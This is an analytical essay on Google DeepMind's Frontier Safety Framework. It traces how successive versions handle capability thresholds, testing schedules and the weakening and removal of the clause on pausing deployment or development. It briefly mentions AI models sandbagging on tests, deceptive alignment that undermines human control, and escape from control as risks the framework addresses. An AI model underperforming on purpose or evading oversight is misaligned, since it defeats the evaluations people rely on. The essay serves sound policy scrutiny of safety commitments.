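# Response plans and holds on development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

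## What the framework is and what a hold would mean

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a public document in which the company explains what it will do as its AI models become capable of helping to cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. Google DeepMind is the division of Google that develops the Gemini models (Fortune, 2025). It published the framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The framework covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Google deals with less extreme risks mostly under separate policies.

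A model may become dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready. One possible response is a hold, in which Google stops releasing or developing the model until they are in place. Whether the framework obliges Google to do this depends on the version. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold or take other steps. Under version 2.0 (2025), Google's response plan "may" include a hold. Versions 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) contain no such sentence and instead set conditions that a model must meet before release and before further development.

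### The four versions

Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt a policy of this kind, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance. Many others followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it contributed expertise to the first version of Google DeepMind's framework. An earlier edition of the comparison (METR, 2025) listed as a common element a commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right mitigations (the policies' usual word for safeguards) are available. So holds were common in such policies when Google was writing its own.

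Version 1.0 appeared on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it as preparation for risks that existing models could not yet pose, and gave early 2025 as the target for implementing it fully. The framework is seven pages long and openly exploratory. One table lists five levels of security and another lists four levels of protection for released models, but Google DeepMind left matching these levels to particular dangers for later.

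Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025, having already used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists the main additions as a recommended level of security for each dangerous capability, a more consistent review before general release, and a first approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

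Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes three changes. Google added manipulation to the list of dangers. It extended its safety reviews, which had previously concerned public release, to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. It also described its risk assessment in more detail, including how it decides that a risk is acceptable.

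Google announced version 3.1, a smaller revision dated 17 April 2026, in a note added to the September post. It introduced tracked capability levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It also raised the recommended security for several dangers and added a glossary. The GovAI researcher notes that the text now refers to "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind", which puts the commitments in the name of the whole company.

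Version 3.1 appears to have been the latest version of the framework as of early December 2026. Google DeepMind's safety page still listed it as the latest at the end of July, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against tracked capability levels, a term introduced in that version.

### From a test result to a decision

The framework is built around thresholds called critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is a capability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause the harm, then determines the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 covers four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour; and machine learning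 research and development together with misalignment. In the last domain, the concern is that models could speed up AI progress beyond society's ability to manage it, or that they could escape human control.

The cyber domain has a single CCL, "cyber uplift level 1". Uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines the level as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

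Earlier definitions were more concrete. Version 1.0 had two cyber levels, and a model reached one of them if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. Version 2.0 also had two, and a model reached one of them if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. An evaluator could at least try to measure those things. Expected harm is harder to measure, because it also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well defenders would respond. Flynn and colleagues describe the newer definitions as sharper because they single out the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. They have a point, since a tenfold saving on an attack that defenders can easily repel is not a severe harm. But under the newer definitions, Google has to estimate conditions in the world as well as the model's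 skill before it can say that a model has reached the level.

Before a new Gemini model's first release outside the company, Google normally runs early warning evaluations, which test how close the model is to each CCL. It sets an alert threshold a little short of each CCL, so that a result past it means a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. If the new model crosses the alert threshold for cyber, Google assesses how near the model is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, bringing in outside experts if it sees a need.

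It then draws up a response plan, which is its decision about what to do. Most response plans centre on mitigations. If the model turns out to be far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, though, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. An alert therefore does not slow anything down by itself. (Nor is an alert threshold the same thing as a tracked capability level, as the GovAI researcher notes: a tracked level marks a lesser danger in its own right, while an alert only marks the approach to a CCL. Version 3.1 has no tracked level for cyber.)

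Google sorts mitigations into two kinds. Security mitigations keep outsiders and rogue insiders from stealing a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware needs them to run it. In version 3.1 these measures also protect the weights against unauthorised changes. Theft matters because someone who holds the weights can remove most of the safeguards, as Google DeepMind explained when it published version 2.0. A thief could then use the Gemini model's cyber skills for requests it would normally refuse.

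For the cyber CCL, Google recommends Security Level 2+. This combines the second of the security levels that RAND, an American research institute, defined for protecting model weights with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. These measures include background checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response. Google concedes that state actors might want a model with these abilities, but it doesn't recommend a higher level because it argues that automated cyber defence would reduce the harm from a theft and that stricter security would sacrifice too much innovation.

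Deployment mitigations apply to a model that people are already using, and they don't help once someone outside Google has the weights. Google can train the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, monitor how people use it, close accounts, verify users' identities, and pay outsiders to report ways around the safeguards.

When a model has reached a CCL, Google also writes a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that the severe risks tied to that CCL have fallen to an acceptable level. A safety case for the cyber CCL might cite test results showing that the model refuses dangerous requests and that attackers rarely trick it, and add that only a small group of customers will have access. Google may also consider whether a rival's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case one more such model would add little risk. An internal body, which the framework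 calls only "the appropriate governance function", then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google releases the model outside the company only if that body agrees that it is.

### Holding back a release and stopping development

A hold becomes an option when this process stalls because the mitigations a model needs do not exist yet or do not work well enough. Google could then hold back the release, or take the very different step of stopping the model's development.

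A hold on deployment keeps a trained model from the public, but the weights remain on Google's machines and employees may go on using and improving the model. This protects against misuse by customers. A criminal who would have used the model to plan an attack on a power grid has no access to it, and Google gains time to finish monitoring or refusal training that was behind schedule. The hold does little to prevent theft and nothing to prevent harm from the model's use inside Google.

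Holding back a finished model mostly means delay. Google loses revenue, and some customers will go to a competitor. The public loses the model's legitimate uses, which for cyber skills include finding and fixing the same flaws that an attacker would exploit. Dragan and colleagues acknowledged that mitigations in general may slow innovation and make capabilities less widely accessible. Google can still sell the model as soon as the safeguards pass review. It can also limit a release to a few trusted outsiders, as it did with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

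A hold on development means that training stops. Its scope is not entirely clear, because the glossary in version 3.1 defines four kinds of deployment but not development. On a narrow reading, Google would break off a training run or stop tuning a finished model. On a broad reading, it would also not start on a more capable successor. In either case, the purpose is to keep a dangerous capability from emerging while Google is unprepared for it, so that there is no dangerous model to be stolen or used inside the company.

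The two holds, on deployment and on development, correspond roughly to the two kinds of mitigation, deployment and security. In Version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that models should not reach a CCL without appropriate security mitigations, and that models that had reached one should not be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations. Holding back the release is enough if refusal training is late, but not if security is late, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model has the capability, whether or not Google ever sells access to it.

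Stopping development hurts a company far more than postponing a launch. Google would have to leave expensive computing hardware idle or find other work for it, and every later model that builds on the halted one would be delayed too. Competitors would keep training in the meantime. Google DeepMind describes security as a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if the others do not take them too. The same reasoning applies to a hold on development. If a rival is three months behind and does not stop, a long pause at Google postpones the arrival of the dangerous capability by about three months. A hold by one company is therefore likely to achieve less, though it would still leave thieves with one fewer set of weights to target.

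Timing matters more for a hold on development than for a hold on deployment. Google can cancel a launch on the last day and still get the full protection of a hold. But it can test a model only after at least partly training it. If the tests show that the model has reached the cyber CCL, stopping the training does not remove the capability from the weights, and Google must either secure the weights or delete them. A hold on development works only if it begins before the model reaches the CCL, so its value depends on how early Google gets a warning.

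## What sets off a response plan

Google uses early warning evaluations to start a response while a model is still below a CCL, which leaves time to build safeguards before they are needed. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework, it promised to run these evaluations often enough to have warning before a model reached a CCL.

### From a test score to a plan

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the 50 hacking challenges that Google and an outside partner wrote for the cyber tests. Twelve of them are hard enough to suit an experienced professional. Each of the 50 covers a single task that tends to slow attackers down, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The model works as an agent that can run commands and scripts and search the web. It gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counts the challenge as solved if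 any attempt succeeds.

One success in 200 is a sensible standard for an early warning, because an attacker can try many times and a skill that a model shows only occasionally may well be reliable in its successor. Google also gives the model scaffolding, which is software that helps it plan and use tools, because the alert would come too late if testers got less out of the model than attackers later will. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on that possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

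After an alert, Google still has to find out how close the model is to the CCL. (In version 1.0, Google DeepMind called the alert threshold the "pass" condition, so passing was a cause for concern.) For cyber, Google had a second set of challenges ready, 13 in all, each simulating a whole attack from scouting the target to moving through its network. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold on the first set but solved none of the second from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model was below the CCL.

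Specialists make this decision after reviewing the results and allowing for error in the tests. If they cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, Google records that uncertainty and chooses its mitigations accordingly.

The alert sets off a response plan. In the glossary to version 3.1, Google DeepMind says the plan is meant to prepare for future models that reach the CCL. The plan is therefore often mainly for a later model than the one that set off the alert. If the plan works, Google uses the time between the two models to get its safeguards ready.

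### When Google tests

An alert threshold is useful only if Google DeepMind tests its models often enough to notice when one crosses it. In version 1.0 of the framework, it aimed to test them every time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods. If a new algorithm achieves the same performance with half the calculation, a model trained with it has roughly twice as much effective compute as actual compute. Google DeepMind's definition combines model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute into a single number using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds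 to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can add abilities with little extra compute. This is presumably why Google DeepMind measured fine-tuning in months rather than in compute.

The tests had to match this schedule. Google DeepMind wanted to be confident that a model would reach the alert threshold while it was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the CCL. This safety buffer was as long as the interval between tests, so a model that narrowly missed the threshold in one round should still have been short of the CCL in the next.

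In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced its numerical testing intervals with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also said it would test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors and, where appropriate, assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training. Dropping the compute rule was defensible, because two models with the same effective compute may differ a good deal in hacking skill, and a company can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to think. But the definition of an alert threshold still depended on when the next tests would take place. Without an interval, nobody outside Google can work out how far below the CCL the threshold should be.

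Version 3.0 has a firmer rule that ties assessments to events. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment. It also assesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. To decide whether a later version qualifies, it runs general benchmarks, for example when a round of training finishes.

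Tying a full assessment to a model's first release ensures a test around that time, which a rule based on compute does not, but the release may come long after the model acquired its abilities. Google says that it carries out parts of the process throughout development, but neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 lists the start of internal use as an event that requires a full assessment. A late assessment matters a lot for theft, which can happen before any release, but hardly matters for misuse by customers, who have no access until then.

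Version 3.1 keeps the assessment before a model's first external deployment, now called a critical capability assessment, and sets out a lighter check for later versions of the model. After a round of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial large run), Google DeepMind considers factors such as the model's origin, size and benchmark scores. It may also run shortened early warning evaluations. A full assessment follows only if the new model version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Under version 3.0, a material increase in capability was enough to require a full assessment.

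The lighter check can apply to many versions, because Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A version with six more months of fine-tuning could go through the lighter check alone, whereas the schedule in version 1.0 of the framework would have called for two rounds of testing in that time. The lighter check does save effort on trivial updates. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar earlier version, used general capability tests to establish that the final version was not materially different, and ran a few more CBRN tests on it as a precaution.

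Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first decide that the risk of the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL. The exception is reasonable for misuse, because Google has to assume the worst about the model's abilities. But it lets Google release a model outside the company before anyone has measured how close the model is to a CCL.

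### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

How much time a buffer gives Google depends on how fast its models improve. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a sixfold increase takes ln 6 / ln g years. That is about 15.5 months at fourfold annual growth and about 9 months at tenfold. These growth rates are illustrative, not estimates of Google's actual pace.

If Google needs 12 months after the alert to build the safeguards for a CCL, it finishes with more than three months to spare at fourfold growth. At tenfold growth, the model reaches the CCL almost three months before the safeguards are ready. Google must then either hold development for about three months or go ahead without adequate protection.

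These figures assume that Google tests the model just as it crosses the alert threshold, which it usually won't. On the schedule in version 1.0, a model could be just short of the threshold in one round of tests, and Google would not test it again until effective compute had grown sixfold. By then the model would be just short of the CCL, and almost the whole buffer would be gone. If the tests fall at random points, Google has on average half the buffer left when it gets the alert. That is under 8 months at fourfold growth and under 5 at tenfold growth, both less than the 12 months it needs.

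A buffer as long as the interval between tests guarantees a warning before the CCL but may leave no time to act on it. Google could fix this by setting the threshold earlier or testing more often. If it kept the sixfold buffer but tested at every doubling of effective compute, at least a threefold increase would remain after an alert. That increase would take 9.5 months if effective compute grew fourfold a year, and just under 6 months if it grew tenfold.

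An annual growth rate also doesn't show how quickly compute increases within a single training run. A six-month run on a fixed set of computers, for example, uses a sixth of its compute in the first month. If the model only just reaches the CCL at the end of the run, the last sixfold increase before the CCL takes five months, however slowly the industry as a whole is moving. For fine-tuning, the buffer in version 1.0 was only three months.

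The time needed to build safeguards, the other half of the comparison, is harder to estimate. Some safeguards, such as extra refusal training, are familiar and fairly quick to build. Others may have no known solution, in which case no buffer is reliably long enough to develop them. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described the technical options for its highest level of deployment protection, which was meant to prevent any access to a dangerous capability, as "an open research problem".

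Google can shorten the wait by starting before an alert, and in version 3.1 it says that it applies mitigations before a model reaches a CCL where appropriate. But it also says that it may settle on the specific mitigations only when a model reaches the level, because it cannot always foresee what a model beyond the current frontier will require. This makes a hold more likely to be necessary, since Google cannot use the buffer for work that it cannot plan until the model has reached the CCL.

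### Where Google's judgement enters

Google makes a choice at nearly every step of the procedure. It picks the tests, and it has to retire a set of challenges once a model solves almost all of them, because that set cannot show how much better the next model is. The choice of tests can decide the outcome. In the cyber case, Google treated success on the first set of challenges as a reason for an alert and failure on the second as evidence that the model was below the CCL. That is plausible, since real attacks have many stages. But the CCL is a level of expected harm, and someone has to judge how many solved challenges correspond to it.

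Google DeepMind also sets the alert thresholds. Version 3.1 gives no scores for them, and the company can base them on expert opinion and "other sources of information" as well as test results. The glossary places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical capability levels (CCLs). Version 1.0 gave this distance as a number, which outsiders could dispute.

Since version 2.0, Google has reserved the right to adjust alert thresholds, or to test more often, if rapid progress makes the buffer too short. Such an adjustment makes the alert come earlier. Under version 3.1, Google can also move the threshold so that the alert comes later, if a model turns out to be far from the CCL. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the response plan for such a model could instead add further tests to show when stronger mitigations were needed.

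Allowing this makes sense because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, every more capable model after it will probably cross it too, and Google can't learn anything from an alert that is always on. The problem is that Google decides whether the alert was premature, and Google would also bear the burden of responding to it.

An alert threshold can also move indirectly when Google redefines the CCL above it, as it has done twice for cyber. This may affect which models cross the threshold. In the CBRN domain, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed it, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not under the recalibrated version 3.0 of the framework.

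Judgement matters most in machine learning research and development. Google's main test for Gemini 3 Pro in this area was RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. Google used five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that require internet access. It reasons that a model with low scores is unlikely to speed up AI research much, because the tasks are only a small part of what researchers do. That also makes a high score hard to interpret, since a model could do very well on five short tasks and still be unable to replace a research team.

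Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence of whether models are speeding up AI research. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind explains that tests for other dangers must be cautious because outsiders may work harder to draw out a model's abilities than Google does when assessing the risk. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so if its own researchers are not moving much faster, probably nobody else is either. In its Gemini 4 Argon report, Google considers whether its research has sped up from end to end and finds no significant acceleration.

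This is more direct evidence than a benchmark score, though outsiders can do little to check it. It also tends to arrive late, because a model reaches the "acceleration" CCL when it "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. By the time a substantial speed-up appears in Google's records, the model has already reached the level. To get an early warning, Google would have to set the alert threshold at a smaller speed-up and be able to distinguish it from normal variation in the pace of research.

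## The wording on holds, from "would" to "may" to nothing

An alert can come too late for Google to finish its safeguards before a model reaches the CCL. In versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind covered that case in one sentence, the hold clause, which was the only sentence in either version that mentioned stopping a model's development. Google DeepMind rewrote the clause in February 2025 and dropped it in September 2025.

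| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses the alert threshold before "mitigations at appropriate levels are ready" | A model crosses the alert threshold, and Google finds that "readily available mitigations" may not be enough | No hold clause | No hold clause |
| Verb | "would" | "may involve" | None | None |
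| Alternatives to a hold | "additional protocols", such as more precise tests | None named, but a hold is optional | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| What Google holds | Further deployment or development | Deployment or further development | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| What ends the hold | Not stated | Adequate mitigations "can be applied" | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Outcome the clause has to secure | Appropriate security before a model reaches a CCL, and appropriate deployment mitigations before release | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
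| Option if the model is far from the CCL | Not treated separately | Further assessments | Further assessments | A new alert threshold |

### Version 1.0: a choice of means

If a model crossed the alert threshold before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols". The stated purpose was to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security mitigations or was deployed at that level without appropriate deployment mitigations.

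The one example of an additional protocol is a more precise early warning evaluation. Unlike a hold, a better test doesn't protect anything, but it can show Google how much time is left before a model reaches the CCL. Suppose a model seems likely to reach the cyber CCL after six more months of training, and the security it will need is nine months away. Google could keep training for a while, because the clause was only meant to keep the model below the CCL until the security was ready. A more precise test would help Google decide when to stop. It might also show that the CCL was a year off, in which case Google would not have to stop at all.

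If the finer test confirmed the six months, Google would have to stop developing the model by the sixth month and wait for the security team to catch up, unless it could find a way to train the model without giving it the dangerous skill. More testing would not keep the model below the CCL, and neither would monitoring its users. The "or" gave Google a choice of means, but the purpose required a hold on development whenever nothing else would work.

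The purpose also determined which kind of hold Google needed. Google would have to hold development if security was late, but only deployment if refusal training alone was late. Late refusal training would not prevent a release while the model was still below the CCL.

This is the strongest reading of the clause, and the rest of the document gives reasons to doubt that Google DeepMind meant it as a promise. One reason is that the company wrote that it "will" formulate a response plan when a model crosses the threshold, but that it "would" put the model on hold. The difference may be accidental, since "would" is ordinary English for a hypothetical case, but the wording still reads more like a description of what the company expected to do than a commitment to do it.

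Google DeepMind also called the whole framework exploratory and based on preliminary research. In *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety plans, concluded from this that the framework contained no commitments. He also pointed out that it often uses the word "aim" and never uses "commit". He thought it was too imprecise for Google DeepMind to commit to, because it did not specify which mitigations should follow from which test results.

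Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, answered in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post that the team preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix any problems, since the science was at an early stage. Shah also clarified that, unless otherwise stated, "deployment" meant deployment outside the company, so a hold on deployment would not have stopped Google from using the model internally.

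Stein-Perlman did not discuss the hold clause itself, but his complaint about precision applies to it. The clause depended on which mitigations were "appropriate", and Google DeepMind had not yet matched its security levels to the CCLs. An outsider could never have shown that Google had let a model reach a CCL with too little security, because Google could have replied that the security it had was appropriate. The clause fell far short of a commitment that anyone could check, but it did state an outcome that Google would have been embarrassed to miss, which is more than Stein-Perlman credits it with in his summary.

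The "would" clause was current for less than nine months, and Google was still putting the framework into practice for most of that time.

### Version 2.0: an optional hold

Under version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or further development "until adequate mitigations can be applied". This applies to a model that has crossed an alert threshold and "may be assessed to pose risks" for which readily available mitigations "may not be sufficient".

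The word "may" appears three times here, with different effects:

- In "may be assessed", it describes something that could happen after an alert. Google has to find that the model poses a risk of this kind before the clause applies. Under version 1.0, an alert and unfinished safeguards were enough.
- In "may not be sufficient", it makes the clause more cautious. Google doesn't have to be sure that the safeguards will fail, because a serious doubt is enough.
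- In "may involve", it makes the hold optional. Google can have an alert, a finding of risk and doubts about every safeguard within reach, and still decide to carry on.

The phrase "readily available" also changed the trigger. The clause in version 1.0 depended on whether the safeguards were ready, while the one in version 2.0 depended on whether safeguards that Google could easily obtain, including ones the framework does not describe, would be good enough. If a model's monitoring system were six weeks behind schedule, the delay would have triggered the clause in version 1.0 but probably not the one in version 2.0, because monitoring is a readily available safeguard even before anyone has finished installing it.

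The larger change was that the clause no longer fixed the outcome. In the earlier example, a model will reach the cyber CCL in six months, but adequate security is nine months away. Under version 2.0, Google could train the model past the CCL in the sixth month, leave the weights poorly protected for another three, and still comply with the clause. No decision about a hold could violate it, because it says only that a plan "may involve" one.

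Without the stated purpose, the clause also gave no guidance on which kind of hold fits which problem, so Google could respond to a risk of theft only by postponing the launch.

The loss was greater for development than for deployment. Elsewhere in version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that general release "takes place only after" a governance body has found the safety case adequate. This is firmer than anything in the old hold clause, although it did not cover releases with significant restrictions on who could use the model or how. No similar sentence covered further development. Google DeepMind did recommend a security level for each misuse CCL, but it presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other companies adopted similar ones. (It left that remark out of version 3.0.)

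Google DeepMind did not promise in either version to keep a model from reaching the cyber CCL until its security met the second RAND level. That promise would have combined the definite outcome in version 1.0, which did not define a security standard, with the defined standard in version 2.0, which made the response optional.

Version 2.0 did improve the clause in one respect, by saying that a hold would last until adequate mitigations "can be applied". At least on paper, this rules out announcing a one-month pause and then resuming with nothing fixed. Read literally, the phrase would let Google resume once the mitigations existed, even before applying them, but Google DeepMind presumably meant to apply them first. Google also decides what counts as adequate. The end condition matters only if Google chooses to begin a hold, so it does not make up for the loss of the fixed outcome.

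Neither version of the clause makes clear what would happen to a model already on the market. In version 1.0, "further deployment" suggests Google would stop extending access, and "putting deployment on hold" in version 2.0 might or might not include withdrawing the model. Anthropic was more explicit in the policy METR quoted in its December 2025 comparison. If Anthropic could not reduce the risk by other means, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, and it would delete the weights if it could not protect them.

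### The case for "may"

There are good reasons not to make a hold automatic. An alert is only an early warning, and the right response depends on the danger. If customers might misuse the model, Google could release it only to a small group of vetted users, or switch off the tools that make it useful to an attacker. If someone might steal the weights, Google could move them to a more isolated system. A rule that always required Google to stop development would halt work unnecessarily when the only thing missing was a filter on the public version.

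In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also described its CCLs as conservative and said it was unclear how far they would lead to real-world harm. An alert comes before a model reaches a CCL, so a compulsory hold at the alert stage could cost Google and its customers a great deal without protecting anyone.

A strict rule could also bias the judgement that triggers it. If an expensive training run must stop automatically whenever safeguards are found to be possibly insufficient, the people making that judgement will be under pressure to avoid such a finding. They can express doubts more freely if doing so doesn't stop the run.

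These are reasons to let Google choose how to respond, but version 1.0 already allowed it to use any of the measures above instead of a hold, as long as they achieved the stated outcome. The need for flexibility therefore justifies the "or" in version 1.0 better than the "may" in version 2.0. The concern about pressure is harder to answer, because it applies to any rule with burdensome consequences, including the one in version 1.0. But it is a reason for having people independent of the project make the finding, and it doesn't require Google to make the consequences optional.

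Google DeepMind did not explain the new wording in version 2.0, although it used footnotes there to explain why it replaced the levels of deployment mitigations with a single process and why it removed a separate risk domain for autonomous models.

Google DeepMind used firmer language about procedure. In the copy of *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) held by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, internal governance bodies "will" review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google DeepMind thus committed to having a plan approved, but not to what the plan would contain if the safeguards fell short.

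### Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no hold clause

In version 2.0, the hold clause came just before a sentence that allowed for further assessments if a model was still far from the CCL. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept that sentence almost word for word and deleted the hold clause. This left the passage on response plans with an option for when an alert came too early but no option for when safeguards weren't ready in time, and version 3.1 didn't add one.

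The glossary defines response plans as preparation for "future models", which makes a hold on development more relevant, even if there is little reason to stop work on the current model. If the safeguards for the next model are late, the obvious precaution is to delay that model. The definition therefore doesn't explain why response plans no longer include a hold. The glossary also appeared seven months after Google DeepMind had removed the clause.

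Google is still free to decide whether to put a model on hold, as it was under version 2.0, so strictly speaking the deletion removed no obligation. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 instead set conditions under which Google considers the risk acceptable for "further development or deployment". The governance function must approve a safety case before external deployment, while the condition for further development concerns only security.

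For releases, the review in version 3.0 is an improvement on an optional hold. It applies to external deployments in general, including restricted ones that version 2.0 left out, and to large-scale internal use of models that reach a CCL for machine learning research and development. For someone concerned mainly about misuse by customers, version 3.0 is better than version 2.0.

For development, however, the new conditions apply later than the hold clause did. Google could use the hold clause after an alert, while the model was still below the CCL, but the conditions for further development apply only to a model that has reached a CCL. Until then, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable because the model should not have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. In the example with nine months of security work left, Google could therefore train the model for the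 full six months without failing any condition. The security condition would apply only after the model had gained the dangerous capability, when it would be too late for a hold to prevent that.

Google can avoid this by starting its security work early, but version 3.1 leaves the timing to Google's judgement. In version 1.0, the purpose of the hold clause was to have security in place before a model reached the CCL.

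Google does not say in either version what it would do with a model that failed the conditions for further development. The closest passage says that Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A hold would be an obvious response in that case. Version 2.0 contained a similar passage, but its hold clause at least mentioned that Google might also stop.

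Even an optional clause can be useful. An employee who thought training should pause could point to a published document in which Google DeepMind listed a pause among its possible responses, and a journalist could ask whether the company had considered one. Both can still raise the idea under version 3.1, but the framework no longer mentions it. This loss is modest compared with the one in February 2025, when Google DeepMind changed a hold from a fixed outcome to an optional one.

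### Whether Google explained the removal

Flynn and colleagues did not mention holds in their post announcing version 3.0, nor did Google in the note on version 3.1 that it later added to the post.

The framework itself does not record the removal either. Version 3.0 ends with a section called "Past Updates and Changes", which lists only the dates of earlier versions. Version 3.1 lists six changes, none of them about holds, as expected since the clause had already gone. For version 3.0, which removed the clause, it gives only the date. A reader who wants to find the change has to compare the texts of versions 2.0 and 3.0.

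Google DeepMind may have dropped the hold clause while adapting the framework to new regulation. METR quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Version 3.0 is organised around a similar test, and its section on updates refers to "systemic risk". If Google DeepMind had this test in mind, it may have thought the hold clause redundant, since a model with unacceptable risk would not go ahead anyway. This is a guess, and the two tests differ in wording. The Code uses the word "only", whereas Google DeepMind wrote that it would consider the risk of further development acceptable "if" certain conditions were met.

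### How METR counts Google

METR's comparison of safety policies is a useful check on this reading because it has a category for companies that set conditions for halting. An early edition covered halting development and halting deployment under one heading. METR later split the heading in two, and it has counted Google under both.

The March 2025 edition is based on version 2.0 of the framework. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in seven. It quoted the hold clause, including the words "may involve", as evidence that Google would halt deployment. This reading was generous, since METR defined the category as "commitments to stop deploying" models whose safeguards are not ready. The sentence that allows general release only after approval of the safety case would have been better evidence.

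The December 2025 edition is based on version 3.0, which has no hold clause. METR counted Google as it had before, although the totals rose to nine policies for deployment and eight for development. Under both headings, METR now quoted the same passage on the conditions for acceptable risk. It left out Google DeepMind's statement that deployment mitigations are required "only for external deployment, not further development". Google must have its refusal training and monitoring in place before external deployment and, for machine learning research and development, before large-scale internal use. A reader of the quotation alone would think that Google needed them before it could continue training a model.

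METR had some reason to count conditions of this kind. If a company will proceed only when the risk is acceptable, its definition of acceptable risk also determines when it will stop. METR seems to have treated xAI the same way. In March, when xAI had only a draft policy with provisional thresholds, METR did not count it under halting deployment. By December, xAI had published numerical criteria for acceptable risk, and METR included it.

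But several other companies in the same category were much more direct. In the policies METR quoted in December, Microsoft said it "will pause development and deployment" if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, said it must pause further capabilities development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Anthropic said it would pause training until it had met its security standard. Version 3.0 of Google's framework has no comparable statement, and counting the policies that contain halting conditions does not show this difference.

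Version 3.1 came out after METR's December edition. Google still belongs under halting deployment, as long as deployment means release outside the company. The case for counting it under halting development is weaker. Google DeepMind removed the words "for example", which introduced the conditions in version 3.0, so they are now easier to read as requirements rather than illustrations. But security is still the only condition for further development, Google can meet it by judging its existing security adequate, and the framework does not commit Google to stopping if it fails to meet that condition.

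## What must be in place before release

Google removed the hold clause in version 3.0 but kept a condition on release that can have the same effect. Under version 3.1, external deployments of a model at a CCL "take place only after" the governance function has found the residual risk acceptable, based partly on a safety case. Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are working.

Suppose a model has reached the cyber CCL and testers can still get it to write attack code. The safety case fails, and Google keeps the model inside the company while it repairs the refusal training. Nobody has to argue for a hold, as someone did under the old hold clause, because the model can't be released until someone successfully argues for releasing it. To outsiders, the launch may just look late.

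The condition applies only if Google finds that the model has reached a capability level, so it does not apply when an evaluation wrongly places the model below that level.

### Which releases need approval

| | Releases outside Google | Use inside Google | What Google needs first |
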